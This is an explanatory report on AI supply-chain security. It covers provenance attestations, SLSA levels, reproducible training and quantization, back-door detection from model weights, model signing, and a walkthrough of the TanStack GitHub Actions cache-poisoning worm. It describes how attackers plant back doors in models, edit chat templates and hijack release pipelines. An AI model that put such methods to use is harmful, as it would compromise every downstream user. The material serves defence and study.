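# Checking the security of AI supply chains: provenance records, independent inspection and government standards

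## What an AI supply chain is and what can be checked in it

An AI supply chain consists of the hardware, software, data, models and services that go into an AI system, along with their makers. An attacker who tampers with a component, or finds a weakness its maker left in it, may be able to attack everyone who uses the system. Few buyers can inspect what they receive, so most rely on the supplier's word. Companies, researchers and governments have tried to replace some of that trust with checks that someone other than the supplier can do. These include signed records of how a component was made, inspection by outsiders, shared technical standards and rules on who may sell to the government.

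### Behind one chatbot answer

Suppose a customer types a question into a bank's chatbot. The bank's program adds some instructions, may fetch a few documents from a database, and sends everything to a company that hosts the model. The host's gateway routes the request to one version of the model, and a program called an inference engine runs it. The model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The host often runs a smaller copy of the developer's released file, made by quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. Another program may filter the answer before the customer sees it.

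To produce the weights, a developer collects text, cleans it, has people or other models label some of it, and runs training software on the result. Many developers instead start from another organisation's model and fine-tune it, which means adjusting it on a smaller set of examples. Training and fine-tuning run on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs). The chips and circuit boards carry firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware.

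*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), finds that an attacker could interfere with a model at almost every step along this path. The attacker can poison the data while the developer gathers or cleans it, attack the training platform, or alter the weights on a model hub, a site from which people download models. In February 2024, for example, researchers reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the largest such hub, that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them.

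An AI system's software alone is more than any buyer could read. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) tried to measure it in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They listed the jobs that an AI system needs done, from handling data to serving answers, had a language model propose open-source projects for each, and kept only the 48 projects that a primary source showed were used in production. These projects declare 4,664 packages as dependencies, and including those packages' own dependencies brings the count to 11,508. The chosen projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the indirect packages another 309 million, nearly four times as much, for a total of about 392 million.

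The total of 82.6 million lines is a rough estimate. Counting all 48 projects pushes it up, since no single chatbot needs to run them all. But it leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, which Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace, and closed software, including most chip firmware. Where the code sits may matter more than the total. Some 51 million of the lines belong to shared systems, such as those that package, release and monitor everything else, and an attacker who gets into these systems can reach data, training and hosting together. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the automated release system of LiteLLM, a library that many AI applications use to call models, and published a version that stole cloud passwords and access keys.

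### Three questions, and one small package

A check on a component can address its identity (whether it is the component its maker released), its origin (whether the maker built it the way they say) or its behaviour (whether it behaves safely). A component can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a file may be exactly what the maker released even though an intruder had already altered it on the maker's build machine. A file of unknown origin may also be harmless.

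An invented package, trimtext, shows which tools help answer which question. It is fifty lines of code that shorten an over-long question before it goes to a model. Its author, Ana, keeps the source code in a public repository. An automated service called a build platform turns the source into the file that people install. That file goes to a public registry, where the bank's engineers download it.

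Ana can publish a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from its contents. Changing even a comma in the file changes the hash. The engineers compute the hash of their own copy and compare it with Ana's. If the two match, their file is the same as hers, provided they got her hash from a place the attacker could not edit. An attacker who controls the registry page can replace both the file and the hash.

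A digital signature addresses this problem. Ana signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key vouched for this exact file. The signature doesn't protect the engineers if a thief has the secret key, or if they have mistaken a stranger's public key for Ana's. Signatures also help only when people use them. Hugging Face let its users sign their models, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few did, probably because managing keys is tedious.

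Neither tool shows where a component came from. For that, the build platform can issue an attestation, which is a signed, machine-readable statement about a component. In this case it ties the hash of the trimtext file to a particular revision of Ana's source code and to the platform that built the file. A record of where a component came from and how it was made is called its provenance. An attacker who swaps the file after the build cannot produce a matching attestation, but an attacker inside the build system can, because the genuine platform will sign whatever it builds. Cesarano and Monperrus give the LiteLLM attack as an example of the second kind of attack. Published standards grade build platforms by how well they resist it.

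A bill of materials is a structured list of a product's components. For trimtext, it might name two other packages and their versions. When someone discovers a flaw in one of them, the engineers can search their lists to see immediately whether they use that package. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish this list, which covers what is in a product, from signed provenance, which also covers how the product was made. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and training details. In practice, the links for models are incompletely recorded. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that developers keep adopting models with known security problems despite published advisories, and that tracing the spread of such a model requires combining several unconnected data sources.

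The strongest evidence of origin comes from a reproducible build, which gives identical bytes when anyone repeats it from the same inputs. The engineers take Ana's source, run the build on their own machine and compare hashes. If the hashes match, they no longer need to trust the build platform. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that Debian and other free operating systems have worked on reproducible builds for years because published source code does not protect a user from a compromised build server unless someone can confirm that the program came from that source.

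Each of these checks depends on a root of trust, a component or party whose honesty has to be assumed because the check itself cannot test it. The signature depends on Ana and her key, the attestation on the build platform, and the rebuild on the engineers' compiler. If Ana's source code sends each customer's question to a stranger, a perfect rebuild will do the same, so somebody has to read trimtext's fifty lines to learn how it behaves.

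### Why weights are harder to check than code

If the engineers download a model instead, they can check its hash and signature in the same way, because weights are a file like any other. Its origin is harder to check.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that a model cannot be checked by training it again and comparing the bytes, because two runs of the same training on the same machines give different weights. This is partly because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two 4s are added first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial results in an order that can vary between runs. Training involves a vast number of such sums, and each step starts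 from the result of the last, so the differences build up.

They then consider an attacker who has broken into a training cluster and planted a back door, a hidden way to make the model misbehave that only the attacker knows. The model still comes with a valid attestation because the genuine cluster signed it. Rerunning the training on clean machines produces different bytes, but this would happen even without an attack, so the mismatch isn't evidence of one. On this view, an attestation only shifts the buyer's trust from the file to the signer.

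The argument is sound for training as most developers do it, but its premise, that training is "inherently non-reproducible", has become doubtful within the year. Hatta calls full reproducibility "difficult but not impossible" and lists what a developer would have to specify exactly: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn, the software tools and the hardware. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn achieved full reproducibility for a model of 1.6 billion parameters. They distinguish determinism, where one machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine give results that match to the last bit. Their software does every sum in one fixed order, derives each random number from a seed and a position, and feeds in the text in the same sequence however many machines share the work. Gensyn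 released the data, the state of the model at every hundredth step and a hash for each step, so that an outsider with a consumer GPU can rerun a single step and compare the result.

No single machine could replay the whole training run, so the scheme depends on many volunteers each replaying a few steps. Training was also slow, running at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software, and Gensyn could afford to train on only around a tenth of the text used for a comparable open model, which does better on benchmarks. The replay uses RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library, which remains part of the root of trust until someone writes an independent version.

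Exactly repeatable training may be starting to need less extra computing time. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on the fact that a sum with no rounding error comes out the same in any order. The method looks for a quick proof that the chip's fast arithmetic was already exact, and uses slower, exact arithmetic where it finds none. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched bit for bit on AMD and Nvidia chips. The method added 12 to 61 percent to the time of each step at the larger input sizes, though the tests ran for only 200 steps, a small fraction of a real training run. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek already builds determinism into its training software to find bugs and explain sudden jumps in error, but an outsider who lacks the data cannot make use of that repeatability.

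A client who pays another firm to fine-tune a model might settle for spot checks. In the scheme of Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, the provider seals a record of every training step before the auditor chooses which ones to rerun. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

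where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *n*. With 200 steps and 10 picks, that comes to 5 percent for one false step and 41 percent for ten. Those are poor odds against a careful cheat, and Xia and colleagues try to better them by looking harder at steps with unusual readings. This helped against altered training settings and backfired in one test where the provider had quietly skipped steps. They also exclude harmful data that the provider has openly declared. A replay, even a complete one, can show only that the training went as described.

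The remaining thing to check is the model's behaviour. An engineer can read trimtext, and a specialist can take apart a compiled program, but nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of numbers. Testing can also miss a back door, because the back door has no effect until the input contains its trigger, a word or phrase that the tester does not know.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to detect back doors from a model's weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model of 270 million parameters. It flagged 40 of 47 models with a back door and 7 of 320 clean ones. This is a good laboratory result, but if one model in a thousand had a back door, a buyer would get about 25 false alarms for every real find. The method also needs a trusted copy of the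 original model, and it caught none of 48 back doors in adapters, small add-on files that many people use in place of full fine-tuning. When the summary came instead from running the models on six sample tasks, the same language model caught 46 of the 47 back doors in fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 in adapters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary cases, again on small models, but also found ways to defeat the method.

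None of this contradicts the findings of TrojAI, a programme on hidden back doors that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2019. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that analysing weights works best on small models with clean examples for comparison, and is much less effective on large ones. They consider detecting back doors in large language models an unsolved problem and advise organisations to combine provenance checks with testing and continuous monitoring.

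### Who does the checking

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI developers make claims that evidence could support or refute. They noted that users, regulators, academics and even rival developers might want to test these claims, but conceded that some important claims can't be tested this way. When a claim can be tested, it matters a good deal who runs the test.

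The supplier has the source code, the data and the logs, so it could answer all three questions better than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable answer. A self-attestation is a supplier's signed promise that it meets a standard, with no outside check. Anyone who accepts one is trusting the supplier to be both candid and competent.

Buyers usually have little means of finding out the truth about a model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available for anyone to run, can at least hash the file. Customers of a hosted service receive only answers, and the host can change the model that produces them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, while customers had no earlier version to go back to. Someone with the same weights could check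 an answer by rerunning the question. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that answers repeat exactly when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the split of work across chips stay fixed. Customers of closed models do not have the weights, but some hosts offer them remote attestation, a signed report from the machine's hardware on the software it is running.

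A paid reviewer can see a supplier's confidential material, but buyers then have to trust that the fee did not make the reviewer lenient and that the supplier ships what it showed the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues favour outside audits as an alternative to self-assessment, and they wanted a task force to work out how to pay for them. Xia and colleagues' design offers no protection if the provider and auditor collude.

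An industry body can write one shared standard, so that a single review serves many customers. But its members are often the suppliers, who may prefer a standard they already meet, and a mistake in a shared standard spreads to every product that follows it. A state can compel access, pay for inspections that no single buyer could afford, and ban a supplier from its market. But its intelligence service may prefer to leave a weakness unfixed, or the state may be in a dispute with the supplier's country.

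## The TanStack attack of May 2026 and its valid provenance records

On 11 May 2026 an attacker took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages from TanStack, a family of free JavaScript libraries for building web applications. One of the packages gets more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The malicious versions came with genuine provenance records. These had valid signatures and named TanStack's real repository and release process, so an engineer who checked these details would have found nothing wrong.

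### How the attacker reached the release process

TanStack keeps its source code on GitHub and builds its packages on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build platform. A workflow is a list of steps that the platform runs automatically after an event such as a release. Anyone can copy a public repository, change the copy and send the owners a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. Projects often run workflows on pull requests too, to test a change before anyone reviews it.

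Tanner Linsley, TanStack's founder, gives a timeline of the attack in TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026). It began with a workflow that measured how a proposed change would affect package size. TanStack had set up the workflow to run outsiders' code with the same trust as code from its own repository. The attacker opened a pull request, and the workflow ran the code in it without anyone's approval.

That code then tampered with a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later runs don't have to download them again. The size-measuring workflow shared its cache with the workflow that releases packages. Once the altered files were in place, the attacker removed the changes from the pull request and closed it. The workflow's author had tried to confine strangers' code to a read-only job, but GitHub's permission setting did not cover the cache.

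Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started a release. The release workflow loaded the altered files from the cache, and the attacker's code ran. It took the temporary identity that lets the workflow publish and uploaded packages directly to npm, the main registry for JavaScript. A second merge, about a minute after the first, started another release, and its uploads came about six minutes after the first ones.

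Linsley says that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the over-trusting workflow, the shared cache and the identity that the build could access. None of them was new. Two weeks before the attack, *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) pointed out that GitHub had warned about this kind of workflow in its documentation since 2021. Attackers had already combined such a workflow with a poisoned cache to put a cryptocurrency miner into two versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. Until the TanStack attack, GitHub left it to each project to act on the warning. In June, GitHub (2026) changed the standard tool that workflows use to fetch code so that it blocks the common forms of this mistake by default.

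### How the worm spread

Installing one of the bad versions ran the malware, which collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm and sent them out over an encrypted messaging network. The malware was also a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It looked up which other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the malware inside. It reached more than 170 packages, according to SLSA, the industry project behind the most widely used scale for build security. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security company Wiz attributed the attack with high confidence to a group called TeamPCP.

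One victim was the French AI developer Mistral, whose software kit lets programs call its models. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's infected device. CIRCL's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* lists the npm copies of the kit as available for about three hours. They did no harm because the malware looked for a file that did not exist. But the malware in the copy on PyPI, the main registry for Python, began stealing credentials on Linux machines as soon as a program loaded the kit.

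Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, fared worse. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the malware ran on its build machines at 19:21, within about a minute of the first upload to npm. Staff replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. Three days later an intruder used it to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. Grafana says its code was downloaded but not altered, and the outside investigator Mandiant found no tampering in the repositories that supply users. However, the review's timeline also lists malicious changes that began on 14 May and that staff undid on 17 May, so Grafana's statement seems to cover what users received, not every internal repository.

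The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no misuse of the certificates, but the company replaced them. Cancelling the old Mac certificate immediately could have stopped Macs from opening genuine OpenAI apps, so the company gave Mac users until 12 June to update.

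### Short-lived identities and the records they sign

A long-lived signing key is hard to replace after a theft, as OpenAI found. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this problem by not using long-lived keys. When a workflow runs, GitHub can give it an OpenID Connect (OIDC) identity token, a short-lived signed note that identifies the repository and workflow. The workflow generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for minutes, that ties the public key to the workflow's name.

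The workflow then signs the package's provenance record and deletes the secret key. Sigstore enters the signature in a transparency log, a public record whose entries nobody can alter or remove without detection. Someone who installs the package months later can check the signature, read the workflow's name in the certificate and confirm from the log that the workflow signed the record before the certificate expired. Some developers now sign model files the same way.

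npm accepts the same kind of token in place of a password. TanStack had told the registry to trust its release workflow, so its maintainers needed no stored password to publish, and Linsley reports that nobody stole one. But a token identifies a workflow and cannot distinguish between the programs running inside it. Any code in TanStack's release workflow could obtain the right to publish, and no person had to approve each upload. The short life of the token made little difference, because the attacker used it straight away.

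The same token let the attacker obtain valid signatures from Sigstore. SLSA defines the format of the signed record, which has these fields:

| Field | What it records | How a user should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The name and hash of each file the build produced | Compare the hash with that of the downloaded file |
| `predicateType` | The format of the record and its version | Use it to read the rest |
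| `buildType` | The kind of build, which fixes the meaning of the inputs | Compare it with the kind expected |
| `externalParameters` | Inputs that the project controls, such as the repository and branch | Check them; the list must be complete only at Level 3 |
| `internalParameters` | Settings that the platform chose | No check needed if the platform is trustworthy |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Files that the build fetched, with their hashes | Expect gaps, even at Level 3 |
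| `builder` | The platform's identifier, `builder.id`, with optional details of its version and parts | Accept only known platforms |
| `metadata` | The run's number and its start and finish times | Use it to find the logs |
| `byproducts` | Logs and other leftovers | Keep them for investigating incidents |

The platform, repository and workflow entries in the provenance records for TanStack's malicious packages were all accurate, but the records had no field for the poisoned cache. SLSA's format omits a build's interactions with the cache and treats their safety as part of what `builder.id` represents. Users therefore need another source to learn whether the platform keeps its caches separate.

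### The dispute over Level 3

SLSA's *Build* sets out the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) that apply to build platforms. Level 1 requires only a record of how a package was built, which may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform must generate and sign the record itself, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 adds protection during the build. The platform must stop runs from influencing one another, "even within the same project", and must keep its signing secrets inaccessible to the build steps that the project writes.

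StepSecurity, a company that analysed the attack, said the malicious packages carried valid Level 3 records, and several news reports repeated this. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the platform was not Level 3. The provenance built into npm reaches only Level 2. It can expose an impostor who registers a lookalike package, because the impostor cannot produce a record that points to TanStack's repository, but Level 2 does not require builds to be isolated from one another.

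SLSA has an interest in defending its own scale, but anyone can check this answer against the specification. The record has no field for a level, which instead follows from `builder.id`. In this case, `builder.id` named an ordinary machine hosted by GitHub. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project has to hand its build to a shared workflow. TanStack used its own release workflow, so the packages were at Level 2. The rule against sharing caches was in the specification before the attack, and Linsley says that the release workflow loaded the poisoned cache "entirely as designed". This counts against the suspicion that SLSA struck the platform off the list only after it had failed.

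SLSA is also right that isolation would have prevented the cache poisoning. If each run had kept its own cache, the altered files would never have reached the release workflow, and this attack would have failed. But SLSA concedes in the same account that users cannot tell from a record whether the code that ran was the code the producer meant to run, and that no later check of the record can make up for this. StepSecurity had already made this point in the statement that gave the wrong level for TanStack's packages.

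Isolation between runs would not have blocked the LiteLLM compromise of early 2026. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how the attackers got in through a compromised dependency of the release system. A release workflow loads such a tool on purpose, so a Level 3 platform would have loaded it too. If the tool changed the package during the build, the provenance record would have been valid at any level. If it only stole a password and the attackers uploaded their version from elsewhere, a user who required a record from LiteLLM's usual platform could have caught them. Attackers can also get in through security tools. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) recounts how TeamPCP used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a scanner that many projects run in their build pipelines.

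Level 3 also changes whom users have to trust. On GitHub, they rely on whoever controls the shared workflow instead of each project's developers. This is probably an improvement, since one workflow is easier to guard than thousands, but someone still has to examine it. SLSA's *Verifying build platforms* says that consumers cannot trust a platform at this level without some proof that its builds are isolated. Much of that proof comes from engineers who inspect the platform by hand. The scheme proposed in SLSA's *Build Env Track Basics* would supply some of it automatically, through signed records of how the platform's own machine images were produced and how the platform deployed them.

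### What each remedy would have caught

An isolated builder would have stopped the TanStack attack at the cache. TanStack has since gained much the same protection by cruder means. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that it switched off its caches and removed the trigger that had let strangers' code run with the repository's permissions. It has also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, but fears losing newcomers, since many maintainers start by contributing this way.

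Isolation protects a project less when its workflows have excessive permissions. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes an attack on Nx, another JavaScript project, in which the same trigger and needlessly broad permissions let attackers extract an npm token, which they could use to publish from any machine. Provenance from an isolated builder would then help only if users, or the registry on their behalf, rejected packages that lacked it.

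Source-review records would not have caught the TanStack attack. These records show how each change entered a repository, and Level 4, the highest grade in SLSA's *Source*, requires two trusted people to review every change to the protected branches. The attacker's code never entered TanStack's main branch, and the two fixes that triggered the releases were harmless, so their review records could have been perfect. A second reviewer might have objected when TanStack first added the risky workflow, but the workflow's author had already seen the danger and believed that the read-only job dealt with it. The records are better suited to catching an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account and tries to merge bad code alone.

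The attacker's malware accidentally broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed and the official publishing step never ran. Packages still appeared on npm. SLSA argues that an alarm for uploads from failed runs would have detected this within minutes. TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload.

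An automatic block triggered by the first run's failure could have kept out the second set of malicious versions, which was half of the 84. Linsley's timeline shows the first run ending at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its upload, and the second set arriving at 19:26:14. The block would probably have come too late for Grafana, where the malware was running by 19:21, and it would not have removed the versions already on npm. The registry does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff, which added hours during which people could still install the malware. An attacker who left the tests intact would not have triggered the block, and Linsley thinks such an attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

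An independent rebuilder does not depend on the attacker making a mistake. It builds the package from the public source code on its own machines and distributes it from its own repository. Because it does not use TanStack's cache, its copy would have been clean. If the build is also reproducible, the rebuilder can compare its copy with the one on npm, as the bank's engineers could with trimtext. The malicious versions contained a file of about 2.3 megabytes that a clean build would not have produced, so the hashes would have differed.

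This is the best of the four remedies against a hijacked pipeline, but it has limits. Like the rebuild of trimtext, it cannot catch malicious source code, and a rebuilder that uses the same compromised tool may produce the same compromised package. Many packages do not build reproducibly, so there is nothing reliable to compare. XZ Utils is a compression library whose maintainer gave in to a long pressure campaign and handed over access. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists release files that outsiders could not reproduce as a contributing factor in that case.

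Rebuilding also takes time, and a machine that installs new versions immediately, as Grafana's evidently did, will install them before the result is known. Users can allow for this by refusing packages published too recently. OpenAI was already rolling out such a setting, along with software to check the provenance of new packages, when the worm arrived. OpenAI says the updated configuration would have prevented the download, but the two affected devices did not have it yet. TanStack's packages would have passed a provenance check, so it was probably the waiting period that would have helped. Even a one-day delay would have covered the half-hour before the first public report, provided somebody was examining the new versions in the meantime.

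## Signed models and the compressed copies people run

Since 2025, developers have had a common format for signing models. But people who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, often made by a third party, and the developer's signature does not cover it.

### One signature for a whole model

A model usually comes as a folder of files that includes the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works on. The folder often also includes a chat template, which puts the user's question and the operator's instructions into the model's input format. An attacker can change how the model behaves by editing only the template.

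The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation, uses one signature to cover the whole folder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's files unchanged. To check a model, the user's program verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list. An attacker who edits the template would also have to change the manifest to match, which would break the signature.

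The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends this format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that a list of hashes is quicker to check than one hash of everything, because a computer can hash many files in parallel and skip those it won't use. Speed matters because CoSAI wants users to check a model just before loading it, not only after downloading it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash a model of 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Gan and Ghodsi's software, which hashes on the GPU, was up to 269 times faster.

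Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested a template-based attack on models signed this way and found that the signature did not protect users. Signing the whole folder would have stopped the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs, where people expect to edit templates and settings freely.

### Who signs

Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer introduced the format in June 2025, with help from IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Red Hat, among others. Signers can use a company certificate, a plain key pair or one of Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

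Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC. According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs each model just before publication and marks it with a "Signed" badge. Nvidia's instructions tell users to check the signature with a certificate that they also download from NGC. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace both the model and the certificate, so it is safer to use a certificate saved from an earlier visit.

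IBM signs its Granite models. Its *Granite trust, safety and security* lists the certificate fingerprints that a successful check should show, so users can compare the result with a source other than the download itself. IBM still calls the feature experimental, and switched from Sigstore to conventional certificates with version 5.0.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model hub, which tried to spare developers the work of signing by automatically signing each model during upload under the uploader's account name. Such a signature cannot reveal a change made before the upload, so CoSAI advises developers to sign at the end of training too. It would also not help much if a thief took over the account, because the hub would presumably sign the thief's model as readily as GitHub's platform obtained signatures for TanStack's attacker. The risk is real;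 in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) mention that researchers once found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. They recommend recording every signature in a public log, which works only if developers keep checking it for signatures they did not make.

Meiklejohn and colleagues report that under 2 percent of Hugging Face models use commit signing, the hub's older signing method. The figure comes from studies published in 2023 and 2024 and excludes OMS signatures. One of those studies, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), found that uploaders signed only about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes to Hugging Face models in 2023, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a registry for Java packages that requires signatures, 97.1 percent of files had one, although roughly a quarter of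 the signatures failed verification. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest software supply-chain attacks on record, had no discernible effect on signing in any of the registries. A signing requirement from Hugging Face would probably increase adoption more than another well-publicised attack would.

### Can an outsider rebuild the copies?

Even if every developer signed its models, many users could not check the signatures because they run compressed copies. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy is less than a third of that size and fits on an ordinary laptop. Most such copies use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on personal computers. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who quantize and redistribute models now influence a meaningful share of what typical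 users can run.

Tracing a copy to its source can be hard. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6 percent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face have a listed source model, though some of the others are originals that don't derive from another model.

CoSAI tells anyone who quantizes a model to sign the result. The signature identifies who made the copy, which is useful after an incident, but it doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original. A dishonest person could add a back door while quantizing the model and sign the altered file with a valid key. The developer's signature can't reveal the change because it covers only the original file's bytes. To check the copy against the original, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare the result with the published copy.

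Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider has enough information to do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each one they chose a representative file and downloaded only its header, the first few megabytes, where the format keeps its records. They then looked for everything a rebuild would need:

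- the full-precision weights;
- the calibration file, if the publisher had used one;
- the version of the quantizing program and the settings of the machine that built it.

No repository had all of these. The sources were obtainable for 148 of the 198, so those repositories lacked only the version and build settings. That count is generous because it accepts a repository if the parent model it names is public, even though the publisher of a fine-tuned model quantized different weights from the parent's. The count drops to 111 if the repository itself has to supply the full-precision file.

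The zero is partly due to the file format, GGUF, which has no field for build settings. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the written descriptions of all 198 repositories. Nineteen named the release of llama.cpp, but none named the compiler, the program that turned llama.cpp's source code into a working quantizer. Liu and Tsai contrast this with Debian, where more than 96 percent of packages rebuild exactly in continuous tests. However, the Debian figure measures successful rebuilds, whereas Liu and Tsai counted records that would let someone attempt one.

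They then tried some rebuilds. They chose four of the repositories, all from a publisher called bartowski who discloses more than most, and took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Working only from the published descriptions, they reproduced one of the eight files. Two details were missing:

- **The recipe.** A label such as "Q4_K_M" names a standard mix of precisions for the different parts of a model. The publisher had changed the mix for three of the four models without mentioning it in the description. The precisions used do appear in the finished file, so a checker can copy them from there.
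- **The treatment of multiplication and addition.** A compiler setting determines whether the quantizing program does a multiplication and an addition as one step or two.

With both details, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, and five on arm64, the kind in recent Macs. The file that failed on both was a 4-bit copy made with an older release of llama.cpp, which tailors its code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Their best attempt matched 170 of the file's 339 blocks of data. The two extra failures on arm64 were harmless because the two kinds of processor store a group of zeros as different bytes but produce the same weights.

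These results show that some of the copies can be reproduced, but they come from one unusually open publisher and do not give a success rate for the other repositories. Liu and Tsai can conclude only that someone willing to guess the missing settings could rebuild at least three of the 198 representative files.

They also tried two files that the same publisher had quantized from an IBM Granite model, and rebuilt both. Since IBM signs its originals, a user could almost follow the chain from IBM's signature to the small copy. The untested link is Bartowski's conversion of the original into the full-precision GGUF file from which the rebuild started. Liu and Tsai checked this step for only one model, a small one from the Qwen family, and reproduced it exactly.

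### How one rounding step changes the stored weights

A quantizer divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a small whole number, called a code, for each weight, so that the scale times the code is close to the original weight. It tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Each addition in that sum has the form *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors round the product, add *c* and round again. Others have an instruction called a fused multiply-add, which does both operations together and rounds only at the end.

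Suppose a block has two weights, 23 and 38, and the machine keeps two significant digits. The program tries a scale of 26 first, then 25, and switches to 25 only if its total squared error is strictly smaller. With 26, the best codes are 1 and 1, which restore both weights as 26, with errors of 3 and 12. With 25, the best codes are 1 and 2, which restore the weights as 25 and 50, with errors of 2 and 12. For each scale, the machine squares the first error, giving 9 for 26 and 4 for 25, and then adds 12 × 12.

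| Scale | Codes | Product rounded first | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1, 1 | 144 → 140, then 140 + 9 = 149 → 150 | 144 + 9 = 153 → 150 |
| 25 | 1, 2 | 144 → 140, then 140 + 4 = 144 → 140 | 144 + 4 = 148 → 150 |

The machine that rounds twice gets 150 and 140, so it switches to 25 and stores the codes 1 and 2. The fused machine gets 150 both times, so it stays with 26 and stores 1 and 1. The second weight decodes to 50 on the first machine and 26 on the fused one. Both are 12 away from the true value of 38, so neither copy is clearly worse, but the files have different hashes.

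Real processors keep many more digits, so such close calls are rarer. Liu and Tsai quantized a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 bits on an Apple computer, with and without fused arithmetic, and 0.22 percent of the weights differed, most of them very slightly. Their x86 version did not fuse because the compiler had targeted the most basic x86 chips, which lack the fused instruction. Liu and Tsai confirmed another developer's earlier finding that this caused the problem.

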